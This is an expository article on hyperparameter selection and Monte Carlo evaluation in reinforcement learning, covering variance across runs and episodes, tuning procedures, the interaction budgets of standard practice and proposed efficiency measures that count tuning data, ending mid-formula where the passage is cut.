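# Hyperparameter selection and Monte Carlo evaluation in reinforcement learning

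## Agents, returns and hyperparameters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers use it, for example, to train programs that play video games or control simulated and real robots.

Every reinforcement-learning algorithm has hyperparameters, which are values the user must choose before training begins. A poor choice can stop a good algorithm from learning anything. People usually choose hyperparameters by training many agents with different values, running each agent in its environment and averaging the rewards. This averaging is called Monte Carlo evaluation, and researchers also use it to compare algorithms. It is simple and assumes very little, but it requires a lot of interaction with the environment,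 which matters much more on a physical robot than in a fast simulator.

### The loop and the return

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step t, the agent observes the state of the environment, S_t, and picks an action, A_t. The environment responds with a reward, R_{t+1}, and a new state, and the loop repeats. The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the reward, and a rule for the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

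A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. An episode is one stretch of interaction from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one trip through a maze. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come:

G = R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + …

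*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, uses a small maze as its first example. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.99, so the return depends only on how many steps the agent takes to reach the goal. An agent that wanders for 200 steps gets a return of roughly 0.13, while one that has learned a near-optimal route of 15 to 17 steps gets roughly 0.85.

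The same policy can earn different returns in different episodes, because the environment, the policy or both may be random. The quantity of interest is therefore the policy's expected return, J(π), which is the average return over all the episodes it could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

Two problems follow from this definition. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes them as prediction, which is determining how good a given policy is, and control, which is determining which policy the agent should use. Choosing hyperparameters involves both. The agent learns a policy under each candidate setting, which is control, and then someone estimates how good that policy is, which is prediction. An inaccurate estimate can lead to choosing the wrong setting.

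### Algorithms, configurations and agents

Patterson and colleagues distinguish "agent" from "algorithm", two words that often mean the same thing in everyday usage, with an analogy from animal research. An agent is a single learner in its environment, like one rat in a maze. An algorithm is a process that produces agents and sets how they start and how they learn from what they observe. An algorithm with some hyperparameters still open is like a species, *Rattus norvegicus*. Once every hyperparameter has a value, the algorithm is fully specified and is like a subspecies, such as the common laboratory rat. One complete choice of values is called a configuration. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) instead uses "agent" for the pair of algorithm and configuration, which Patterson and colleagues would call a fully specified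 algorithm that can produce many agents.

Agents trained with the same fully specified algorithm can still differ. Patterson and colleagues trace the differences to two sources, which they liken to nature and nurture. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so two agents differ before either has seen any data. Each agent then generates its own data by acting, so a small early difference in what it tries can lead to quite different experience later. In a simulator, a random seed controls both sources. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, retrained six small agents under their original seeds and got the same final weights, bit for bit. A run is the training of one agent from scratch under one seed.

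Most published claims are about algorithms, but the measurements come from individual agents. Drawing a conclusion about an algorithm from these measurements takes two inferences, first from a handful of runs to the fully specified algorithm, and then from one or a few configurations to the algorithm as a whole.

### What hyperparameters do, and how many there are

Tang and Zhang, in *Position*, a paper on the cost of tuning, note that the word has no universally agreed definition. They settle on parameters that the user sets before a run and that stay fixed throughout it. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, has three of them and shows what each is for. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, which yields a reward r and a next state s′, it corrects one entry:

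Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that takes the latest reward into account.

- The step size α, also called the learning rate, sets how much of that gap to close. At 0.1 the entry moves a tenth of the way. Large values make the estimates jump about with every noisy reward, and small ones make learning slow.
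- The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. At 0.99 a reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its worth, and at 0.9 it keeps about half of one per cent.
- The exploration rate ε is the probability of taking a random action in place of the one with the highest estimate. With no exploration the agent may never find out that something better exists.

The discount factor can belong to the task or to the agent. Many deep-learning agents discount rewards internally even when the task does not. Patterson and colleagues advise treating such a discount as a hyperparameter and scoring the agent on its undiscounted return, because otherwise changing the discount would also change how the agent is scored.

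DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari video games in the 2010s, replaced the table with a neural network, which added more hyperparameters. The algorithm stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so the user has to choose a buffer size and a batch size. The user also has to set the constants of the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights, and choose the number of layers and their width. The layers and width determine how complicated a policy the network can represent and how much computation each update takes.

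In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) held a full configuration of ten hyperparameters fixed for agents that learn to move simulated bodies from camera images. The configuration included a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 256, a discount of 0.99, and exploration noise that falls from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 500,000 steps. The same paper shows how much one hyperparameter can matter. On a walking task, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 cut the baseline agent's mean score over ten runs from 330 to 26. A modified agent with several stabilising changes scored 962 and 960 at the same two settings, so sensitivity to a hyperparameter depends partly on the algorithm, and changing the algorithm can sometimes remove it.

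Adkins and colleagues counted the hyperparameters of well-known algorithms from four decades. Value-based algorithms, like Q-learning, estimate how good actions are and choose actions based on those estimates. PPO and SAC, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms, adjust the policy directly. The Dreamer series is model-based, meaning the agent also learns to predict its environment.

| Algorithm | Type | Year | Hyperparameters |
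|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | value-based | 1989 | 3 |
| Neural fitted Q iteration | value-based | 2006 | 5 |
| DQN | value-based | 2013 | 16 |
| DQN with prioritised replay | value-based | 2016 | 20 |
| Rainbow | value-based | 2017 | 25 |
| Agent57 | value-based | 2020 | 34 |
| PPO | policy-gradient | 2017 | 24 |
| SAC | policy-gradient | 2018 | 22 |
| DreamerV1 | model-based | 2020 | 26 |
| DreamerV3 | model-based | 2023 | 41 |

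Much of the growth in the number of hyperparameters comes from building new agents on existing ones. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, keeps DQN's 16 hyperparameters and the four that prioritised replay added. It adds five more: three for learning a distribution of returns rather than an average, one for the number of steps to look ahead in each update, and one from a change of optimiser.

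The exact figures depend on the sources used and on what counts as a hyperparameter. Adkins and colleagues took them from tables in the original papers where these existed, and otherwise from the documentation of popular implementations, so the count for PPO includes optional extras such as reward clipping. They also left out network architecture, which Tang and Zhang's definition would include, so the deep-learning entries are too low by that definition. The trend still holds, because differences in counting could not explain a rise from 3 to 41.

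The number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. With three candidate values for each hyperparameter, Q-learning has 27 configurations, while DQN has about 43 million and Rainbow about 850 billion, which are too many to try. According to Adkins and colleagues, many published results rest on a mix of default settings and informal hand-tuning of a few important values such as the learning rate. A systematic search, or sweep, can cover only a few hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues swept four hyperparameters of PPO at five values each, which gives 625 configurations.

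### The Monte Carlo estimate

To value a policy by Monte Carlo, one freezes it, runs it for n episodes, and averages the returns:

Ĵ = (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_n) / n

Each return has expectation J(π), so the average of n returns does too, for any n. The average is therefore an unbiased estimate of J(π), meaning that it may be too high or too low but its expected error is zero. If the returns have standard deviation σ and the episodes are independent, the typical error of the average, called its standard error, is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. With σ = 50, the standard error is 15.8 for ten episodes, 5 for a hundred, and 1.6 for a thousand.

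This is a slow rate of improvement, but the method requires only running the policy and adding up rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* that calculating J(π) exactly is reasonable only when the rules of the environment are known and the states are few. Neither condition holds for a robot or a video game observed through its pixels.

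The argument requires the policy to be frozen. If the agent keeps learning, each episode comes from a slightly different policy, so the average return describes the course of training rather than any one policy. Researchers do report this average, called the online return, for good reasons. An evaluation rollout, by contrast, is an episode run only to measure a frozen policy.

Sometimes we want to evaluate one policy, the target policy π, using data collected by another, the behaviour policy μ. The importance-sampling ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s) corrects for the mismatch. Suppose an episode is a single choice between left, which gives a return of 10, and right, which gives 5. The target policy goes left 80% of the time, so J(π) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The behaviour policy chooses each action half the time, so its returns average 7.5. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for left and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for right.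 Multiplying each return by its ratio turns 10 into 16 and 5 into 2, which average 9 under the behaviour policy. The correction works as long as μ sometimes takes every action that π might take. In an episode of many steps the ratios multiply, and the products can become very large or very small.

### Noise from runs and noise from episodes

The standard error σ/√n concerns one frozen policy. A statement about a fully specified algorithm has to deal with the differences between runs as well. Suppose N runs each produce a policy, and each policy then plays n evaluation episodes. Any single return differs from the algorithm's overall mean for two reasons. The run may have produced a better or worse policy than average, and the episode may have gone better or worse than is typical for that policy. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of true policy quality across runs, and σ_ep the standard deviation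 of returns across episodes of one policy (strictly, the square root of the average variance within a run). Bjorck and colleagues derive the variance of the grand average:

Var = σ_run²/N + σ_ep²/(Nn)

The derivation assumes that runs are independent, and that episodes are independent given the run. Within any run, the episode deviations have mean zero, so they are uncorrelated with the training deviations and the two variances add. Variation between episodes averages out over all Nn episodes, but variation from training averages out over only the N runs, however many episodes are used to evaluate each one.

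If σ_run = 20, σ_ep = 50 and N = 5, then with ten episodes per run the variance is 400/5 + 2,500/50 = 130 and the standard error is √130 ≈ 11.4. With 100 episodes per run, the standard error falls to 9.2. Adding more episodes cannot bring it below √80 ≈ 8.9. The table extends the example to more runs.

| Evaluation episodes per run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1 | 17.0 | 12.0 |
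| 10 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| no limit | 8.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Ten runs with ten episodes each give a more precise estimate of the mean than five runs with a million episodes each. Suppose two configurations have true means that differ by 10, both have the noise just described, and the errors are roughly normal. With five runs per configuration and ten episodes per run, the two would be ranked in the wrong order about 27% of the time. With unlimited episodes per run, the ranking would still be wrong about 21% of the time.

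Training runs take much more computation than test episodes. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, one training run took 200,000 steps, while testing the finished agent once on each of 64 maps took at most 2,048. Extra test episodes add little computation, but past a certain point they also improve the evaluation very little.

That point depends on the two standard deviations, which vary a lot between tasks. Bjorck and colleagues estimated both on five simulated control tasks, from ten runs of ten episodes each. On the walking task σ_run was about 283 and σ_ep about 44, so extra episodes would have made almost no difference. On a reaching task σ_run was about 188 and σ_ep about 420, but even there, going from ten episodes per run to a hundred would shrink the standard error by only about a sixth. However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of a variance, and the tasks were among those with the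 largest spread between runs relative to their mean score, which biases the comparison towards a large σ_run. Bjorck and colleagues acknowledge that extra episodes might help more in other environments.

Reveron-Fonseca has since made the same separation on a grid world with many maps, using 30 runs each of an agent whose network has memory and one whose network does not. Some maps are harder for every agent, which adds another source of variation. This variation shrinks only with more maps, but it cancels when two agents are compared on the same set. Chance in the evaluation episodes accounted for 16% of the variance between runs in final success for the agent with memory and 37% for the agent without. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once would reduce the number of runs needed to detect a five-point gap between them only from 43 to 36.

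The balance also depends on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca scored the same agents on a yes-or-no criterion: whether a run had "acquired" the task by staying above a threshold at two successive checks. Replaying the saved agents with fresh randomness changed the result for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Evaluation noise accounted for about 76% of the variance in that result, so evaluating each run three times instead of once would halve the number of runs needed.

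## Tuning online and comparing learning curves, the standard practice

Papers that introduce a reinforcement-learning algorithm usually include a plot of average return against training steps, with one curve for each algorithm. To produce the curves, researchers first search for a good configuration of each algorithm, then train new agents with it and plot their returns. They use Monte Carlo evaluation in both stages, and every run collects new data from the environment.

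### Two-stage tuning

Patterson and colleagues draw the procedure as a flowchart for comparing two algorithms. For each algorithm, the researcher:

1. chooses which hyperparameters to vary and which values to try for each;
2. trains several agents, with different seeds, under every configuration;
3. gives each run a score, usually some average of its returns, and averages the scores of the runs that share a configuration;
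4. keeps the configuration with the highest average;
5. trains a new and usually larger group of agents with that configuration, using seeds that played no part in the search;
6. plots the new agents' mean return against training steps, with a shaded band for uncertainty.

For a step size, people commonly try powers of two, which cover a wide range with few values. If the best value is the smallest or largest one tried, a better one may lie outside the range, so the researcher should widen it and search again. A sharp change in score between neighbouring values is a reason to try more values between them. Each algorithm should get the same number of configurations, because trying more gives an algorithm more chances to score well by luck. For example, if an algorithm with one hyperparameter is tested at six values, an algorithm with two could be tested at three values of the first combined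 with two values of the second.

A full grid becomes impractical beyond a few hyperparameters, so many researchers use an optimiser, which chooses each new configuration based on the scores of earlier ones. A popular choice is the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which models where good and bad configurations lie and samples from the promising regions. Even with an optimiser, Patterson and colleagues advise several runs per configuration, a check on whether the best values sit at the edge of their ranges, and a second stage with more runs.

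A configuration wins the search partly by luck, so its search score tends to be too high. The new seeds in step 5 give an unbiased score for the chosen configuration, although noise in the search may still have led to the wrong choice. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses one set of seeds for the search and reports results from 100 others in its experiments on bandit problems, which are simple tasks where each choice is rewarded separately. Patterson and colleagues consider the two-stage method a reasonable place to start, and much better than reporting the search scores or tuning by hand, both of which they say are common.

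### Steps, episodes and frames

The horizontal axis of a learning curve can count steps or episodes, and the choice can change which algorithm appears to learn faster. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring and building a model of its environment, and another that reaches the goal in 100 steps. By the second episode, the model-building agent may have a near-optimal policy. It looks much faster when performance is plotted by episode, although it has had about 100 times as much experience. Plotting by step compares the agents after equal experience. Measuring runs in steps also keeps running times predictable, since bad agents often have very long episodes.

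Each return is calculated over a whole episode, so plotting returns against steps requires a rule for assigning a return to each step. Patterson and colleagues give every step the return of the episode it falls in. One agent's curve then looks like a staircase, and averaging the curves of many agents produces a smoother one.

The word "step" can be ambiguous. In the usual Atari set-up, the emulator repeats each action for four frames, so the traditional experiment of 200 million frames is only 50 million agent steps. The newer "100k" benchmark counts agent steps, so it lasts 400,000 frames. The traditional experiment is therefore 500 times as long, not the 2,000 times you would get by dividing 200 million by 100,000. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists other Atari papers that stop at 4, 40 or 100 million frames, and suspects that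 computing budgets explain most of these choices. A learning curve mainly measures early learning if it is still rising when the experiment stops, and also measures final performance if it has been flat for a long time.

The rule for ending an episode affects the returns plotted in a learning curve. According to Castro, some popular Atari libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while others wait for the end of the game, and this setting can make a large difference to DQN's performance. A time limit can matter as much. In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, early agents often needed a few thousand steps to finish their first episode. A later version cuts every episode off at 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues ran the same algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shorter limits made it look better and more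 consistent.

### Online return or evaluation rollouts

Researchers can plot the online return, which requires no extra interaction. Alternatively, they can pause learning at regular intervals and plot the average return of several evaluation rollouts, usually with exploration switched off. Reckless exploration lowers the online return, but it doesn't lower the evaluation return as long as the agent learns a good policy from the experience.

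Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, plotted both measures for the same agents. They trained SAC for 5 million steps on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with 30 runs. Every 4,000 steps they ran ten evaluation episodes in which the agent chose its actions deterministically. They also trained DQN for 4 million steps on a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, with 50 runs and 30 evaluation episodes every 500 steps. In both cases the rollout curve was higher and much smoother than the online curve.

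They acknowledge that the gap was not very large, and they expect a larger one where a single exploratory action can derail the agent. DQN's gap was probably small because its settings cut the rate of random actions to 1% within the first tenth of training. Some of the smoothness comes from averaging 10 or 30 episodes at each point.

The appropriate measure depends on what the simulator is for. Vandergrift and colleagues distinguish solving a simulator, which means finding the best possible policy for it, from using it as a stand-in for a setting where an agent will have to learn while it is deployed. Someone who wants the strongest possible Go player cares only about the final policy, so rollouts make sense. But when an agent learns to dose chemicals while running a water treatment plant, every exploratory dose affects the plant, and nobody ever runs the frozen, exploration-free policy that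 a rollout would measure.

According to Vandergrift and colleagues, most papers that use SAC, DQN and several other well-known algorithms report rollouts, often without making clear which of the two purposes they intend. A rollout curve can still help someone who plans to train for a while and then deploy a frozen policy, but it is a poor guide to how well the agent will perform during training.

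### Reducing a curve to one number

A sweep has to rank configurations, so each run needs a single score. The area under the curve averages return over all of training and favours agents that learn early. A final score averages only the last part. *HARBOR* (2026), on automated robot training, uses both, and computes the final score over the last 5 million steps of a 50-million-step run. It also counts the steps an agent needs to reach a set return. Patterson and colleagues warn that an agent may cross such a threshold by luck, and suggest requiring several measurements in a row above it, for example three.

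These scores can rank configurations differently. Suppose one configuration reaches a return of 80 almost at once and stays there, while another climbs steadily from 0 to 100. The first has the higher area under the curve, 80 to 50, but the second has the higher average over the last tenth of training, 95 to 80. A researcher who tunes for one score and reports the other may therefore choose a configuration that does worse on the reported score.

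Another option is to save a copy of the policy whenever it beats its previous best in evaluation, and report the best copy. Vandergrift and colleagues show that this can make an algorithm look better than it is. They trained PPO for 50 million steps in 20 runs, and its online return rose and then collapsed, while the saved copies kept their high scores. Those copies are useful if the goal is a policy for the simulator, but not if the agent needs to keep learning.

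Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well three rules find the best policy produced during a training run. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, and used 500 starting states to estimate the true return of every policy produced. The first rule keeps the last policy, which is the default in the popular library Stable Baselines3. The second keeps the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes. The third periodically runs five extra evaluation episodes, spaced so that evaluation uses about 20% as many resources as learning, and keeps the policy that performs best in them.

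The rule with extra episodes found a better policy than either alternative in about 66% of comparisons, with about 8% ties. Its advantage was larger when performance had dropped further from its peak. After the largest drops, it beat the last policy every time the two differed. Reusing training episodes helped much less. Those episodes come from a mixture of recent policies, and PPO has already used them to update the policy, so their averages tend to overestimate performance.

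However, keeping the last policy usually worked reasonably well. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each task's training into three phases, for a total of 21 cases. In 20 of them, the last policy typically recovered at least three quarters of the gap between the worst and best policies so far. The other two rules also had some advantage, because the researchers chose their settings by accuracy on these same tasks. The results therefore support extra evaluation mainly when learning is unstable.

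### Why cross-validation does not carry over

In supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, researchers can compare all the candidate hyperparameter settings on the same examples, without collecting new data. In cross-validation, they split the examples into, say, five parts. For each setting, they train a model on four parts and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every part has been used for testing. They then choose the setting with the lowest average error.

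A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting, and its hyperparameters affect how it acts. If an agent with a low exploration rate never opened a certain door in a maze, its data contain no information about what an agent that explored more would have found behind it. Patterson and colleagues add that cross-validation estimates how well a finished model will predict, whereas online reinforcement learning evaluates the learning process itself by the rewards collected during it. There is no separate training phase, so there is no training set to divide.

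The nearest equivalent to cross-validation that Patterson and colleagues can construct uses whole environments as the examples. With ten environments, a researcher could tune on eight, test the chosen configuration on the other two, and repeat until every pair has served as the test. The average test result would estimate how well settings tuned on all ten might perform on an eleventh. As far as they know, nobody has used this procedure, and it might have biases of its own. It also requires a collection of environments similar to the one that matters, which someone controlling a single physical system usually doesn't have.

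Splitting recorded data can work when the agent's actions hardly affect the data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, Avanzi, Richman and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to keep revising an insurer's estimate of what each open claim will still cost. They observe that reinforcement learning has traditionally done without data splitting because data is plentiful. They had a fixed stock of claims, so they split it by date to keep later information out of training. An insurer's estimate has little effect on how a claim develops, so any agent can be tested on the same claim histories. This approach fails for a robot because its actions largely determine what it observes next.

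### The case for Monte Carlo evaluation

Without a validation set, the direct way to evaluate a configuration is to train agents with it and observe their performance. Defenders of the standard practice have good reasons to see this as more than a last resort.

Because the Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased, more episodes reliably bring it closer to the policy's true value. A biased method could still rank a worse policy above a better one, however much data it used.

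Monte Carlo evaluation also needs no model of the environment and no access to the agent's internals, so the same procedure can score a table of Q-values, a neural network or a hand-written controller. This matters when a paper compares very different algorithms, because an evaluation method that relied on an agent's own value estimates would give higher scores to agents that overestimate their returns.

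Alternatives to online evaluation rely on less direct evidence, such as past data. That data may come from policies that rarely took the actions the new policy takes, and Liu and colleagues note that the resulting bias is hard to eliminate. They also observe that even researchers who train agents entirely from recorded data rely heavily on online Monte Carlo evaluation to compare algorithms and tune hyperparameters.

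Finally, it is easy to collect many steps in a simulator, because nothing breaks when an agent fails and a researcher can run many copies of the environment at once. Vandergrift and colleagues mention PQN, a recent relative of Q-learning, which uses up to 1,024 copies. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, uses 20 seeds on each of eight environments and 500 million steps per run, for a total of 80 billion training steps. If a researcher can run that many steps, a complicated method that saves a few million evaluation steps may not be worth the trouble or the risk of bias.

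This argument is strong for simulators, but a sweep selects the highest of many noisy estimates, and that maximum is biased even though the estimate for each frozen policy is unbiased. The claim that steps are easy to collect also fails wherever interaction takes real time, wears out equipment or affects people.

### The interaction bill

Learning curves make it easy to underestimate how many environment steps this practice takes. In a modest experiment, a researcher might tune four hyperparameters with three values each, which gives 3⁴ = 81 configurations. Each configuration gets 5 runs of 1 million training steps, with learning paused every 10,000 steps for ten evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps each. The winning configuration then gets 30 final runs on the same schedule.

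Each evaluation pause uses 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 steps, as many as the agent has trained for since the previous pause, so evaluation doubles every run from 1 million steps to 2 million.

| Stage | Runs | Training steps | Evaluation steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 405 | 405 million | 405 million | 810 million |
| Final runs | 30 | 30 million | 30 million | 60 million |
| Both | 435 | 435 million | 435 million | 870 million |

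The published curve covers only the training steps of a single run, so its horizontal axis ends at 1 million. The whole experiment used 870 million steps, and comparing two algorithms this way would take 1.74 billion. A simulator running 100,000 steps a second would finish the 870 million steps in under two and a half hours, not counting the time for learning updates. A robot acting 20 times a second would need about 500 days of continuous operation.

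More generally, let C be the number of configurations, N the number of runs for each, F the number of final runs and T the training steps per run. If the researcher runs m evaluation episodes of L steps after every K training steps, then

total steps = (C × N + F) × T × (1 + mL/K)

The sweep accounts for 93% of the total steps in this example. A fifth hyperparameter with three values would triple the sweep to 2.43 billion steps. The researcher could halve the total number of steps by scoring runs on online return and skipping the rollouts, but would then be tuning for a different quantity. Evaluating only once, at the end of each run, would add just 1% to the training steps, but the researcher would lose the rollout curve and any chance of detecting an earlier peak.

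The evaluation term mL/K varies widely between experiments. Half-Cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so in the SAC experiment by Vandergrift and colleagues, mL/K is 10 × 1,000/4,000 = 2.5, and each run used 12.5 million steps for evaluation and 5 million for learning. In their DQN experiment, evaluation uses more steps than training if the average episode lasts more than 17 steps.

Evaluation takes far fewer steps when episodes are short. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) reports experiments on a recommendation task with 100 evaluation episodes for about every 10,000 training steps. Episodes last at most 30 steps, so evaluation adds at most about 30% to the number of training steps. Echevarrieta and colleagues set the ratio of evaluation to training directly, at about 20%.

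### What papers report and what they leave out

Recent papers often describe the final evaluation carefully. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power system control, specifies five seeds per task, 10 to 50 evaluation episodes per seed, and 95% confidence intervals. It also records the wall-clock time at every evaluation, so readers can compare learning speed in hours as well as steps.

Papers can still leave out details of training. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the Half-Cheetah curve from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC, using 30 runs where the original had 5. When they followed the paper alone, their average was lower than the published one. They then found that several examples in the SAC authors' code made the agent act at random for its first 10,000 steps, which the paper did not mention. Adding this phase brought their average close to the published one.

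Castro identifies other gaps in Atari papers. Agents typically learn with discounted rewards, but papers report undiscounted returns with little discussion of the difference. Researchers have also largely dropped the early practice of tuning on a few games and testing on others, so they now often tune and test on the same games.

Some papers do state their tuning budget. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) compares algorithms that learn to attack simulated computer networks, and gives each algorithm 250 trials of up to 5 million steps. Each trial includes 100 evaluation episodes after every million steps, and the search can abandon a weak trial after its second evaluation. Tuning therefore takes between about 500 million and 1.25 billion training steps per algorithm.

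*Beyond Softmax* (2025) tests a new way of turning a network's outputs into action probabilities. It tries 160 configurations of eight hyperparameters for each combination of method and environment, then gives the ten best configurations ten new runs each. Training lasts 8 million steps. The total is 260 runs per combination, or about 2.1 billion steps if the search trials ran to full length, but each run's learning curve covers only 8 million. Both papers give their budgets in trials, so readers have to multiply by the number of steps per trial to find how much interaction the tuning took.

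Often even that is impossible. Echevarrieta and colleagues took most of their settings from a public collection of tuned hyperparameters. This is a sensible way to study a typical PPO agent, but their 20% ratio does not include the searches that produced those settings. A researcher who adjusts a few values by hand may have no record of how many runs the adjustment took.

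## The case for counting tuning data against the algorithm

In the example experiment above, a researcher used 870 million environment steps to produce a learning curve 1 million steps long. Some researchers think any statement about an algorithm's sample efficiency should include the other 869 million. Someone with a new task has to find a good configuration before the algorithm will learn well, so the steps used in that search are part of the data they need.

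Tang and Zhang make the most detailed case for this view. They worry that an algorithm that learns twice as fast as its rival but needs ten times as much tuning would look better on a standard learning curve. They argue that tuning takes far more data in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and prove that no general-purpose tuning method can avoid this in the worst case. They propose two measures of efficiency that count tuning data.

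### Shared data and separate data

Let Θ be the set of candidate configurations and |Θ| their number. In supervised learning, a researcher can train and test a model for each configuration on the same labelled examples. Testing more models takes a little more data, because each extra model adds a chance that a bad one will score well by luck. But the probability of a large error in any one test score falls exponentially with the number of test examples, so the number needed grows only with log|Θ|.

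In online reinforcement learning, each agent must collect its own experience. With a budget of T episodes, the simplest method gives T/|Θ| episodes to each of the |Θ| configurations and keeps the best resulting policy. Reaching the same quality as a single well-configured agent then takes |Θ| times as many episodes. On a grid with v values for each of m hyperparameters, |Θ| = v^m, so the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters.

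The table compares supervised learning with reinforcement learning. For supervised learning, it shows how many test examples guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every model's measured error is within 0.05 of its true error, when losses lie between 0 and 1. This number is ln(2|Θ|/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²), from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. The reinforcement learning figures are based on an assumed 1,000 episodes of training per agent.

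| Hyperparameters (three values each) | Configurations | Test examples, supervised | Training episodes, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 738 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,617 | 81,000 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 2,496 | 6,561,000 |

Tang and Zhang think this difference explains why reinforcement learning has so many hyperparameters. Deep learning developed in a field where an extra hyperparameter required almost no extra data, so researchers had little reason to limit the number, and reinforcement learning researchers adopted the same practice.

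### The lower bound

An even split of the budget sounds naive, and a cleverer tuning method might be expected to do much better. Tang and Zhang prove that none can guarantee to. Let ε_θ(T) be the gap in expected return between the best possible policy and the one that configuration θ has learned after T episodes. With an even split, the best configuration ends with a gap of roughly

min_θ ε_θ(T/|Θ|)

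The theorem concerns black-box tuners, which can run agents and observe their returns but know nothing about how the agents work. No such tuner can guarantee a gap as small as

min_θ ε_θ(2T/|Θ|)

with probability above one half. In the worst case, then, even the best tuner saves at most about half of the data.

The proof assumes that agents cannot share data, so no configuration can use another's episodes. It also assumes that a tuner can never safely drop an agent early, because an agent that starts badly may later overtake the rest.

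A small example shows how these premises produce the bound. Suppose there are 81 configurations and a budget of 81,000 episodes. One configuration will find an excellent policy at its 2,000th episode, but until then its returns are identical to the others'. The budget is enough to run at most 40 configurations for 2,000 episodes each. Nothing in the returns indicates which 40 to choose, so any tuner has less than a 50% chance of finding the good one.

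### How far the bound applies

In supervised learning, as in reinforcement learning, the computation needed for tuning grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. A researcher who tries 81 configurations of an image classifier trains 81 models, but all of them can use the same data, whereas each reinforcement learning configuration collects its own. This difference matters little in a fast simulator, where collecting data is little more than extra computation. It becomes important when each step of experience requires something that computers cannot supply, such as time on a robot.

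The bound also describes a worst case in which the performance of one configuration is unrelated to that of any other. In practice, a learning rate of 0.0003 usually behaves much like one of 0.0004, and an optimiser can use this similarity to search a large space with few trials. Hakhverdyan (2024), in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a variant of DQN on Mountain Car, training each configuration for 100,000 steps. A Bayesian optimiser, which models how scores depend on hyperparameters, found a good value for a single hyperparameter within five trials. It needed more than 20 trials to tune several together, but it still did not have to try every point on a grid. The fairly narrow search ranges and sensible defaults for the remaining hyperparameters made the task easier.

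The premise about data sharing fails for many popular algorithms. DQN and SAC are off-policy, so they can learn from experience collected by a different policy, and they already store experience in a replay buffer. Hakhverdyan describes earlier work by Franke and colleagues in which a population of agents with different hyperparameters shares its replay data. Tang and Zhang allow for this exception, since they rule out sharing only for tuners that know nothing about the algorithm's structure. Sharing would help PPO much less because it learns mainly from its own latest episodes. Sharing has limits even for off-policy agents, because a cautious agent's data may contain nothing about the states a bolder one would visit.

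The premise about early stopping is harder to dismiss, because many searches abandon weak trials early and this often works. But it relies on early performance predicting later performance, and the experiments on tuning with short runs described below include cases where that prediction was wrong.

So |Θ| is best read as the number of runs a tuner can need when it has no useful knowledge. Tuning a particular algorithm on a particular task takes between one and |Θ| runs, and only an experiment can show how many.

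### Measures that include tuning

Tang and Zhang nevertheless use |Θ| as the charge in both of their proposed measures. The *effective sample complexity* of an algorithm is

|Θ| × T_θ(ε)

where T_θ(ε) is the number of episodes that configuration θ needs to get within ε of the best possible return. Suppose one algorithm has 9 configurations and its best one reaches the target in 1,000 episodes, while another has 81 configurations and its best one takes 400. The second has the steeper learning curve, but its effective sample complexity is 32,400 episodes, against 9,000 for the first.

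The *effective area under the curve* measures reward during learning, given a total budget of T episodes:

|Θ| × (V_1 + V_2 + … + V_{T/|Θ|})

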